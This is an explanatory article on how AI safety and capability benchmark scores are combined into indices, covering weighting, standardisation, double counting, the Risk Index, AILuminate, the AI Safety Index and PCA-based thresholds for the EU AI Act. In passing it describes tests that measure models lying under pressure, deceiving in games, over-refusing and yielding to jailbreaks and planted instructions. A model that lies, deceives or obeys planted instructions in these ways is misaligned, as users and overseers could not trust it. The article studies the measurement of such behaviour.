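# Combining AI safety evaluations into one index, and handling saturated benchmarks

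## Benchmark scores and what happens when they are combined

Developers, researchers and governments test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. New models are now released with many benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, count 43 in the release of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model. An index combines several benchmark scores into one number per model. Benchmarks overlap, sometimes conflict, and stop being useful once the best models get nearly every item right, so an index's ranking depends a good deal on how its builder combines the scores.

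### What a score records

An item is one question or task within a benchmark. Most safety benchmarks give each response a 1 or a 0, and the model's score is the share of 1s. A model that refuses 240 of 296 harmful requests scores 81%. The behavior that earns a 1 differs between benchmarks. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. On the benchmarks of harmful requests, a 1 generally meant that the model refused. On TruthfulQA, it meant that the model answered truthfully. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, so a 1 there meant that the model answered.

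The benchmarks also use different methods to identify refusals. Two of the eight search the response for set phrases, while others use a second language model as a judge, so their scores reflect the judge's errors as well as the tested model's behaviour.

A share of 1s also leaves out how bad the failures were. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. On the rest, an insult and a set of instructions for a weapon can lower a model's score by the same single point, and averaging the scores later cannot recover the difference.

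### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, while propensity evaluations test what it tends to do, such as refusing a harmful request. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction in those words. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition of capability from philosophy, in which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that could write working malware but always declines has the capability but not the propensity.

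The two also behave differently as measurements. With a capability, more is never worse for success on a task. With a propensity, too much and too little can both do harm. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure $10. They write the probability of success, in simplified form, as

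P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off outside that range, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constant A rescales the peak to 1. If θ lies far below l the first σ is close to 0, and if θ lies far above u the second one is. When u goes to infinity the second factor drops out, and what remains is the ordinary curve for a capability, on which success only rises.

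Refusal is a propensity of this sort, since a model is dangerous if it refuses nothing and useless if it refuses everything. Most benchmarks score in only one direction, so evaluators need one test for harmful requests and another for harmless ones.

Safety testing draws on evaluations of both capabilities and propensities. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence but may be less safe, because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that a model that trails the leaders on general ability can still have dangerous propensities. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has companies examine a model's propensities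 as well as its capabilities when they look for sources of risk.

### The score matrix and its gaps

Any index is built from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Most of its cells are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled 4,493 of the 59,408 cells (7.6%). They then merged variants of the same model or benchmark and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. A stricter rule (20 scores per model, 12 per benchmark) left 41 models and 69 benchmarks, with more than half of the cells still empty.

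Benchmark scores are not missing at random. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) explains that leaderboards rarely run every model on every benchmark, and that popular models are tested on popular benchmarks far more often than obscure models are. The missing scores can distort averages. Suppose most models score about 90 on an easy test and about 30 on a hard one. A typical model that was tested only on the easy one averages about 90, while an equally good model that was tested on both averages about 60.

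The filled cells also have problems, because they mix companies' own reports with independent measurements. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the software that administers a test can change a score by more than 5 points. Running every test oneself removes much of that variation, but some scores can still be missing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran every test on their 192 models, and 134 of them had a valid judgement on every item the study kept.

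### Direction, scale and correlation

Before adding two columns of scores, an evaluator has to make a high number mean the same thing in both. Higher refusal rates usually count as safer, but on the Risk Index of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lower scores are safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that the index averages six tests of hazardous behaviour, including lying under pressure and weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), on a scale from 0 to 100.

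Reversing a column is easy arithmetic, but it can carry a judgement. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard that combines a safety score s with a capability score c as

score = s^(1−w) · (100 − c)^w

where the user sets the weight w between 0 and 1. Take a model with s = 80 and c = 60, and set w to one half. The result is √(80 × 40), about 56.6. Raise its capability to 80 without changing its conduct and the result falls to 40. The term 100 − c treats capability as a hazard in itself, a position some people would accept and others would not.

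Columns also differ in spread. A gap of ten points may be ordinary on one benchmark and enormous on another. Standardising deals with this by rescaling each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

z = (score − column mean) / column standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. On a benchmark with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, a score of 75 standardises to 1.5. On one with mean 90 and standard deviation 2, a score of 93 also standardises to 1.5, so a 15-point lead on the first benchmark counts as much as a 3-point lead on the second. For its capability ranking, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead sets the lowest score in each column to 0 and the highest to 1. Scores of 40, 60 and 80 become 0, 0.5 and 1. If a new model then scores 100, the model at 60 drops from 0.5 to 0.33, even though it hasn't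 changed. Standardised scores shift in a similar way whenever the set of models changes.

Correlation measures how similarly two columns order and space the models. It is the average, over all models, of the product of each model's two standardised scores, and it ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' ranks, which makes it less sensitive to uneven scales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of capability benchmarks. It warns that some pairs share as few as five models, and that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to agree simply because new models beat old ones on almost any benchmark.

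The direction in which a benchmark is scored determines the sign of its correlation with other benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took two refusal tests and one over-refusal test, and found a mean correlation of −0.18 among the three. When they reversed the over-refusal scores, the mean rose to 0.78. The three tests are more consistent after the reversal, but a high combined score then means that a model refuses a great deal, including harmless requests, which few people would call safety.

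Every benchmark also has a maximum score, or ceiling. As the best models approach it, their scores become too close to tell the models apart, which is called saturation. Standardising can then mislead by magnifying small differences. If all models score between 96 and 99, the standard deviation is about one point, so one more right answer in a hundred raises a model's standardised score as much as ten points would on a test with a standard deviation of 10.

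### Double counting

An average also depends on which tests it includes. In the following invented example, models A and B take a refusal test and a test of answering harmless requests. Higher scores are better on both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | 95 | 80 |
| Harmless requests | 50 | 78 |
| **Average of the two** | **72.5** | **79.0** |
| Near-copy of the refusal test | 95 | 80 |
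| **Average of all three** | **80.0** | **79.3** |

Model B leads model A by 6.5 points on an index of two tests. Adding a newly published refusal test, much like the one already included, puts A ahead by 0.7 points, even though neither model has changed.

The near-copy raised the weight on refusal from one half to two thirds. A is 15 points better at refusing and B is 28 points better at answering, so the two models tie when the weight on refusal is 28/43, or about 65%. The increase was therefore just enough to move A ahead of B. There may be good reasons to give refusal two thirds of the weight, but nobody gave any here, and the weight resulted from the number of similar tests in circulation. Standardising the scores does not prevent this, because the copy still has its own column.

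The example also depends on compensation, which means that a high score on one test offsets a low score on another in an average. In an extreme case, a model that refuses every request scores 100 on each refusal test and 0 on harmless requests, so it averages 50 with one refusal test, 66.7 with two and 75 with three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues raise both objections to an unweighted average of the benchmarks they studied, in which the refusal tests do overlap. Merging duplicate columns, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did, removes versions of the same benchmark but can miss tests with different names and authors that measure the same behaviour.

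### Who wants a single number

Benchmark scores are most often used to compare models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) observes that a developer choosing a model to run an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, may go by one safety score. However, the agent-safety benchmarks examined in the paper rank the same models in different orders. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, companies also use safety results when deciding whether to release a model and when marketing it.

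The Center for AI Safety's public dashboard shows its Risk Index beside separate capability indexes. When the dashboard was new, the top model on risk was different from the top model on capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest average, 33.6, while Gemini 3 Pro led both capability indexes and ranked ninth on risk.

Tracking AI progress over years requires a measure that stays useful longer than any individual test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index should reveal trends and changes in the pace of progress. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, which Epoch AI links using models tested on several of them. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* questions using such an index to measure the pace of progress. If benchmark data can show only that one model is better than another, and not by how much, it cannot show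 how fast AI is improving.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. To give regulators a threshold, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining a basket of benchmarks into one capability measure and comparing a model's score with that of a reference model. They used GPT-4o as an example reference model, left the actual choice to the enforcement authority, and recommended revising the basket and the threshold every six months. In a separate study, Vanschoren proposes adding safety benchmarks as a second trigger, so that a model could also qualify because of its harmful propensities. Both proposals are advice from outside experts and do not state the Commission's position.

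Researchers disagree about what to do with the score matrix. Some would average the scores with weights that people choose and defend. Others would take the weights from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most across models. A third group would use item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together, on one scale. A fourth group would not combine the scores at all. The groups disagree about how many dimensions the tests measure, whether safety scores mainly track capability, and what happens to an index when its tests saturate.

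## The case for a weighted average

A weighted average turns one row of the score matrix into an index. The builder gives each test a weight, makes the weights add up to 1, and computes

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ to sₙ are the model's scores, all pointing in the same direction. The weights work as exchange rates. If a test of weapons advice has a weight of 0.4 and a test of insults has 0.1, one point on weapons advice makes up for four points on insults.

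People who favour a weighted average argue that data cannot determine how much each harm should count. A score matrix can show that models differ more on insults than on weapons advice, or that two tests overlap, but not how much worse a bomb recipe is than an insult. That is a value judgement, and defenders of the weighted average want whoever makes it to do so openly, so that anyone who disagrees can change a weight and recompute the ranking in a spreadsheet. They argue that weights from a statistical procedure also affect which harms count, but nobody has had to defend those weights.

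Statisticians had much the same argument about country rankings, which they call composite indicators. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes a description of the two camps. "Aggregators" think a single figure can capture something real and also attracts media and policymakers' attention. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. The handbook doesn't settle the dispute. It acknowledges that building an index depends more on the modeller's craft than on agreed scientific rules, and that the justification for an index lies in whether it suits its purpose and whether peers accept it. It therefore insists on transparency and asks builders to document every step.

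### Building a composite

The OECD lists ten steps, most of which carry over to AI benchmarks. The first is to define what the index should measure. A builder who takes safety to mean refusing to help criminals needs different tests from one who takes it to mean not deceiving the user. The builder then chooses tests for their soundness, relevance and coverage, and checks how they relate to one another. This check would have revealed the near-copy of the refusal test that put model A ahead of model B.

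Next the builder decides how to fill gaps in the matrix, makes all the scores run in the same direction and puts them on comparable scales. Even the rescaling can involve a judgement. The OECD's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking of countries based on eight indicators. The index uses logarithms for telephones and electricity, because these matter more in the early stages of technological advance than later. Going from 10 to 20 telephones per hundred people therefore counts as much as going from 40 to 80.

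A safety index could score failures on a logarithmic scale, so that every tenfold reduction in failures counts equally. Improving from 90% to 99% safe responses would then count as much as improving from 99% to 99.9%. On a plain percentage scale, the first improvement adds nine points and the second adds less than one. Which scale is better depends on how much harm the remaining failures do.

The next step is to choose the weights. The OECD describes several ways of getting them from people, including public opinion and "budget allocation", in which experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. Many index builders instead give every test the same weight. This is also a choice, because harms with more tests then count for more in the index, as with models A and B.

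After combining the scores, the builder runs a sensitivity analysis by repeating the calculation with different choices and checking how much the ranking changes. The OECD recommends varying the indicators, the treatment of missing data, the rescaling, the weights and the aggregation rule. It also wants readers to be able to break the index down into its parts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre's *COIN Tool* implements many of these recommendations for people who build or use such indices.

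### The Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index is a plain average of six tests, where lower is safer. The center runs the tests itself, so all models are tested the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reproduces the component scores as of 15 May 2026. The table below shows four of the eight models that have scores.

| Test | What raises the score | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.1 |
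|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to jailbreaks and planted instructions | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 75.8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Answering hazardous expert questions about viruses | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 98.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Stated confidence that does not match accuracy | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 58.5 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 15.8 |
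| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 56.6 |
| TextQuests Harm | Harmful actions in adventure games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 22.0 |
| **Average** | | **34.8** | **42.3** | **47.1** | **54.5** |

The other four averages were 56.3 for Qwen3.6 Max, 57.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 69.3 for Mistral Large 3.

Because the components are public, anyone can check where a lead comes from. Claude Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points, and the virology test contributes 7.0 of them (a gap of 41.7 points, divided by six). GPT-5.5 does better on three of the other five tests. The six tests have equal weights, but the center averages raw scores, so tests with more widely spread scores have much more influence on the result. Across all eight models, the virology scores run from 42.3 to 100, while the Machiavelli scores run only from 52.0 to 66.1. Standardising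 the scores before averaging them would even out the tests' influence.

Missing scores can also affect the ranking. Qwen3.6 Max has no score for Agent Red Teaming, so its average covers five tests. The seven other models averaged about 72 on Agent Red Teaming, well above most of their other scores. Qwen would need to score below 64.5 on it to stay ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored that low.

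The virology column also shows how easy it is to get a score's direction wrong. The Future of Life Institute describes it as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions, which would make a high number safe. In the average, a high number counts as dangerous, which fits the Center for AI Safety's own description of the test as measuring how useful a model is at answering. A reader who relied on the Institute's description would take GPT-5.5's 84.0 for a good result.

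### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium known for its computer speed benchmarks, reports grades instead of numbers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the MLCommons safety benchmark, which covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, privacy and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law.

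Grading begins with a set of prompts for each hazard, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up conversation. Several language models that the developers fine-tuned for this task then judge whether each answer violates a written standard, and people rate a small percentage of the answers to check the models' accuracy. The grading scheme compares the results with those of a reference system and assigns one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Each chatbot gets one grade overall and one for each hazard.

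Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for people without technical expertise and the hazard grades for specialists, since products differ in the hazards they face. A company that builds a tutor for children can look first at the grades for sexual content and self-harm, and so apply its own weights without doing any arithmetic. Tiers lose detail, however, because two chatbots at opposite ends of a tier get the same grade, and two with nearly equal scores get different grades if a boundary falls between them.

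### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades companies rather than models. Its Summer 2026 assessment covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Benchmark results are only a small part of the evidence. Four of the nine indicators under current harms are benchmark collections, including HELM Safety, which has its own mean score, and the six tests of the Risk Index. Most of the other evidence concerns company conduct, such as whistleblowing policies and the use of outside testers.

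Seven experts read the evidence, and each gives every company a letter grade in the domains they know. Each expert decides how much each indicator matters within a domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale (A is 4.0, B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, down to 0 for F), averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains with equal weight. The four indicators for existential safety therefore count as much in total as the ten for information sharing.

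Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). Anthropic's domain grades were C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, in the order of the domains above. Converted to numbers, these grades average 2.55, a little below the published 2.66. Scores appear to be rounded down to the nearest letter grade, since 2.66 earned a C+ and a B− is worth 2.7. Outsiders can't reproduce the published score exactly because the institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

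High grades in some domains offset low ones here as well. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI systems at or above human level. If the worst domain set the overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The top three would stay in almost the same order, but the industry would look much worse.

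Since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI's score has fallen from 1.17 to 0.65 and Meta's has risen from 1.10 to 1.32. The institute also added two indicators under current harms, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. The published scores do not separate changes in the companies from changes in the index, so comparisons over time need some care.

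### Three ways to combine the same scores

An ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds the scores and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. The minimum keeps only the worst score. In the earlier example, models A and B took a refusal test, a near-copy of that test, and a test of whether they answer harmless requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
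| Scores | 95, 95, 50 | 80, 80, 78 |
| Arithmetic mean | 80.0 | 79.3 |
| Geometric mean | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Minimum | 50 | 78 |

Model A wins on the arithmetic mean and loses on the other two, so the rule of aggregation decides the winner.

The rules differ in how far a strong score can make up for a weak one. Under the arithmetic mean, model A can offset a point lost on harmless requests by gaining one point on a refusal test. Under the geometric mean, percentage changes matter, so offsetting a point lost from 50 takes a gain of about 1.9 points on 95 (95 divided by 50). Under the minimum, no gain on refusal can offset the loss.

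All three belong to one family, the power means:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Models A and B tie when p is about 0.78, so a fairly mild penalty for uneven scores, much weaker than the geometric mean's, is enough to remove A's lead.

Double counting still affects the geometric mean. Adding a second near-copy of the refusal test raises A's geometric mean to 80.9 and B's to 79.5, which puts A ahead again. Exact copies don't change the minimum, but the minimum ignores every score except the lowest, so a model with 50 on all three tests would tie with model A. One faulty test can also give a model a low index score, and adding a test can lower the minimum but never raise it.

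The geometric mean also falls to zero if any single score is zero. Applying it to the Risk Index would first require subtracting each score from 100, so that higher is safer. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 both score 100 on the virology test, so both would get 0 overall, however well they did on the other five tests. The geometric mean also does not work on standardised scores, because about half of them are usually negative. As the OECD warns, a choice at one step can restrict the choices at another.

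### Publishing the parts

Defenders of the weighted average can accept these results. They reply that compensation misleads people mainly when the index hides it, so builders should publish the component scores and a sensitivity analysis. Anyone who sees model A's 50 beside its average of 80 can tell that a high score offset a low one. The sensitivity analysis would show that A wins only under the arithmetic mean, or a mean close to it, and only if refusal has more than about 65% of the weight. A buyer who needs a helpful assistant would then have good reason to choose B.

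The same exercise works on the Risk Index. Claude Opus 4.7 stays in first place when any one of the six tests is removed, though without virology its lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.6. Its worst score on any test is also the lowest of all the models, at 56.0 compared with 84.0 for GPT-5.5. Removing both virology and miscalibration puts GPT-5.5 ahead. The order further down is less stable, and without virology Grok 4.3 drops from third place to fifth. A reader can therefore put some trust in the first place and much less in the third, a difference they could not have seen from the averages alone.

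The reply depends on index builders publishing the component results. The Center for AI Safety publishes its component scores. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, announced a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks and released the results under terms that let others examine and cite them. AILuminate publishes its hazard grades but keeps some of its prompts hidden. Hiding them makes the test harder to train for but prevents outsiders from repeating all of it.

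The AI Safety Index is the hardest of the three to recompute, and its criteria are in dispute. Mistral, which came last, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mistral argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need. The Future of Life Institute marks a company down if users can remove a model's safeguards, and the experts were told that Mistral releases its leading models with no protection against this. Open weighting is supposed to reveal disputes like this one, about values and who should control the technology. But nobody can recompute the ranking without the contested indicator, because the experts grade whole domains and don't score the indicators separately.

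## The case for weights taken from principal component analysis

When models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, the choice of weights matters less, because most sensible sets of weights produce similar rankings. Supporters of principal component analysis (PCA) derive the weights from how the benchmark scores vary together. Anyone who applies the same procedure to the same score matrix gets the same weights. People still choose the tests and the models, but no committee has to defend giving one test a weight of 0.3 and another 0.2.

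### How the calculation works

The weighted sum along which the models differ most is called the first principal component, or PC1. To find it, the evaluator first standardises every column and then computes the correlation between each pair of columns. Suppose there are two coding tests that correlate at 0.9 with each other, and a biology test that correlates at 0.3 with both. The correlation matrix is

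| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding 1** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Coding 2** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Biology** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The weights come from solving

Rw = λw

where R is the correlation matrix, w is the list of weights and λ is a single number. A list of weights that satisfies the equation is an eigenvector of the matrix, and λ is its eigenvalue. By convention the squares of the weights add up to 1, and λ then equals the variance of the weighted sum. PCA takes the eigenvector with the largest λ. Here the weights are 0.657, 0.657 and 0.369, and λ is 2.07. The first row confirms this: 0.657 + 0.9 × 0.657 + 0.3 × 0.369 is 1.36, and so is 2.07 × 0.657.

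The last step, projection, multiplies a model's standardised scores by the weights and adds the results. A model with standardised scores of 1.0, 1.2 and −0.5 gets 0.657 + 0.788 − 0.185, or 1.26.

Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the three columns have a total variance of 3. PC1 has a variance of 2.07, which is 69% of the total, and this percentage is the "variance explained". A high percentage means that one number per model can reproduce most of the differences in the table, but it doesn't show what that number measures. The percentage can't fall below a third, which is what PC1 would explain if the three tests were uncorrelated. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variance.

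### From scaling laws to weights

PCA of benchmark scores became popular as a tool for prediction. A scaling law relates a model's performance to the amount of computation (compute) used to train it. Finding one usually requires training models of several sizes, which few researchers can afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided this by using the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three components together explained about 97%.

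They proposed that all the families share a few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them:

S ≈ θ · log C + ν

Within each model family, scores on the first principal component (PC1) rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and this linear fit accounted for more than 90% of the variation. This is good evidence that PC1 measures something real, because PC1 was calculated without using training compute.

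Ruan and colleagues then used the components to predict performance on harder tasks. After fitting a curve to weaker models, they accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks. However, they used three components and fitted new weights for each task. The weights for agent tasks heavily favored HumanEval, a programming test. The best weights therefore depended on the task, whereas an index based on PC1 alone uses the same weights for every purpose. Ruan and colleagues also warn that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

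### A formula for the EU AI Act

As outside experts, Hobbhahn and colleagues used this approach in a proposal to the EU. They interpret the first principal component as general capability and argue that benchmark scores are potentially a more robust basis than compute or model size, because capability can also depend heavily on training data quality.

They propose a basket of six benchmarks, and their worked example uses four:

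- MMLU-Pro, which asks general-knowledge questions with ten answer options
- GPQA-Diamond, whose questions can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH level 5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, the programming test

The two tests left out of the example evaluate agents on software and machine-learning engineering. All four tests were run on 33 models, and the first three principal components explained 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance. With four tests, a first component that explains 69% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between tests.

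The resulting formula is

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

where M, G, L and H are a model's scores on the four tests, in the order listed above, written as fractions of 1.

GPT-4o, the example reference model, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. The formula gives

1.911 + 1.436 + 1.095 + 1.786 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The study reports 0.993, because it used unrounded weights. A score of 0 means average for the 33 models.

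PCA gave the four tests almost equal weights. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 for GPQA-Diamond, 0.251 for MATH level 5 and 0.233 for HumanEval. The multipliers differ more because the formula also divides each score by the standard deviation of scores on that test, which is about 15 points on GPQA-Diamond and 23 on HumanEval. One point on GPQA-Diamond therefore counts as much as 1.65 points on HumanEval.

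To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in tiers. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The second tier requires 40% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, and only models that pass it take the remaining tests and get an overall score. These percentages are illustrative. Of the 33 models in the example, 14 pass the first tier and 11 of those pass the second. Eight of the 11 have a higher overall score than GPT-4o. With these tiers, a model cannot make up for a very low score on one of the three tests with high scores on other tests.

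A developer that wants to avoid extra legal duties has a reason to score badly, and can see from a published formula which test to fail. The study's answers include a ban on training models on the test questions and checks by the regulator. If the regulator got a substantially better result than the company using the same methods, the regulator's result would override the company's. The study also notes that a low score would hurt the model's reputation with customers.

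The EU does not appear to have adopted a test of this kind. The AI Act's *Article 51* allows benchmarks as evidence of high-impact capabilities, but it presumes such capabilities only when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can add benchmarks through secondary legislation. Bertuzzi reported for the news service MLex in February 2026 that the criteria for designating models with systemic risk were no longer among the Commission's priorities for the year (*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) adds that this may not rule out adopting them in 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the Commission had not committed to updating the compute threshold either. None of these reports mentions an adopted benchmark test.

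### How much the weights matter

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to check how much the ranking changes when the data change. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Their 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.913 means that the two rankings order 23 pairs differently.

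| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 2.5 points | 0.966 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 5 points | 0.913 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 10 points | 0.818 or 0.721 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 10 random models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.993 |
| 20 random models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.978 |
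| 30 random models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.813 |

The study gives two values for the strongest noise without explanation. Only 0.818 corresponds to a whole number of reversed pairs (48) among 33 models, so the other value is probably left over from an earlier version.

The ranking is stable, and the study concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. But PCA seems to contribute very little. Weights estimated from just three models produce much the same ranking as weights estimated from all 33, as one would expect if almost any reasonable weights gave similar results. Hobbhahn and colleagues also say that a simple average would probably correlate strongly with PC1. In the published scores, a plain average of the four raw scores puts the top 20 models in the same order as PC1 and reverses only 4 of the 528 pairs of models, all among the weaker ones.

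The study offers a simpler version, which rescales each test to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights could come from PCA, which would make them about 0.25 each, or the authority could openly choose them according to how important it thinks each test is. PCA was supposed to make such open choices unnecessary. It is still useful as a check, since it can show that the tests agree closely enough for a plain average to be acceptable.

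### Broken runs and the choice of models

Some scores in the example are unreliable. The study describes the example as a proof of concept with many known failures and says that a real version would need far more care. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly used up its text allowance before answering, and scored only 7% on GPQA-Diamond. In the tiered procedure, its 50% on MMLU-Pro would have ended the testing at the first step, so a faulty test could exempt a capable model from regulation.

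Other rows look wrong too. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, scores 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Llama 2 13B scores zero on three of the four tests. QwQ-32B-Preview scores less than 3% on three tests and 80.5% on the fourth. Some odd values may be estimates, because the study filled in a few missing values statistically.

All of these rows went into the fit. Repeating the calculation on the published table reproduces the reported 69% when it includes all 33 models. Leaving some of them out changes the formula considerably:

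| Models in the fit | Variance explained | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 | 69% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Without DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and both Llama 2 models | 78% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Also without Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Gemma 2 9B scored 22% on HumanEval, while the larger Gemma 2 27B scored 71%. Without the five models, HumanEval's multiplier goes from the smallest to the largest. PCA's own weights stay close to a quarter each, but the multipliers change because a few very low scores had made the columns much more spread out.

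Most of the ranking stays the same after this change, but a regulator cares about the threshold. In the published results, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.108, just above GPT-4o. With the five models removed, it falls below GPT-4o. If GPT-4o were the legal threshold, Qwen's status would depend on whether the table included one weak model's poor result on a programming test. The study's robustness test could easily miss this, because it removed models at random and averaged the effect over the whole ranking.

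Even if the faulty runs were corrected, the weights would still depend on which models are in the table, because PCA describes differences within a particular group of models. The *ADELE technical blog*, which favours capability categories defined in advance, makes this criticism of both PCA and factor analysis, a related method. It attributes disagreements between such studies mainly to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little. Hobbhahn and colleagues also list changes in the populations of models and benchmarks among their method's limitations.

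### Variance and importance

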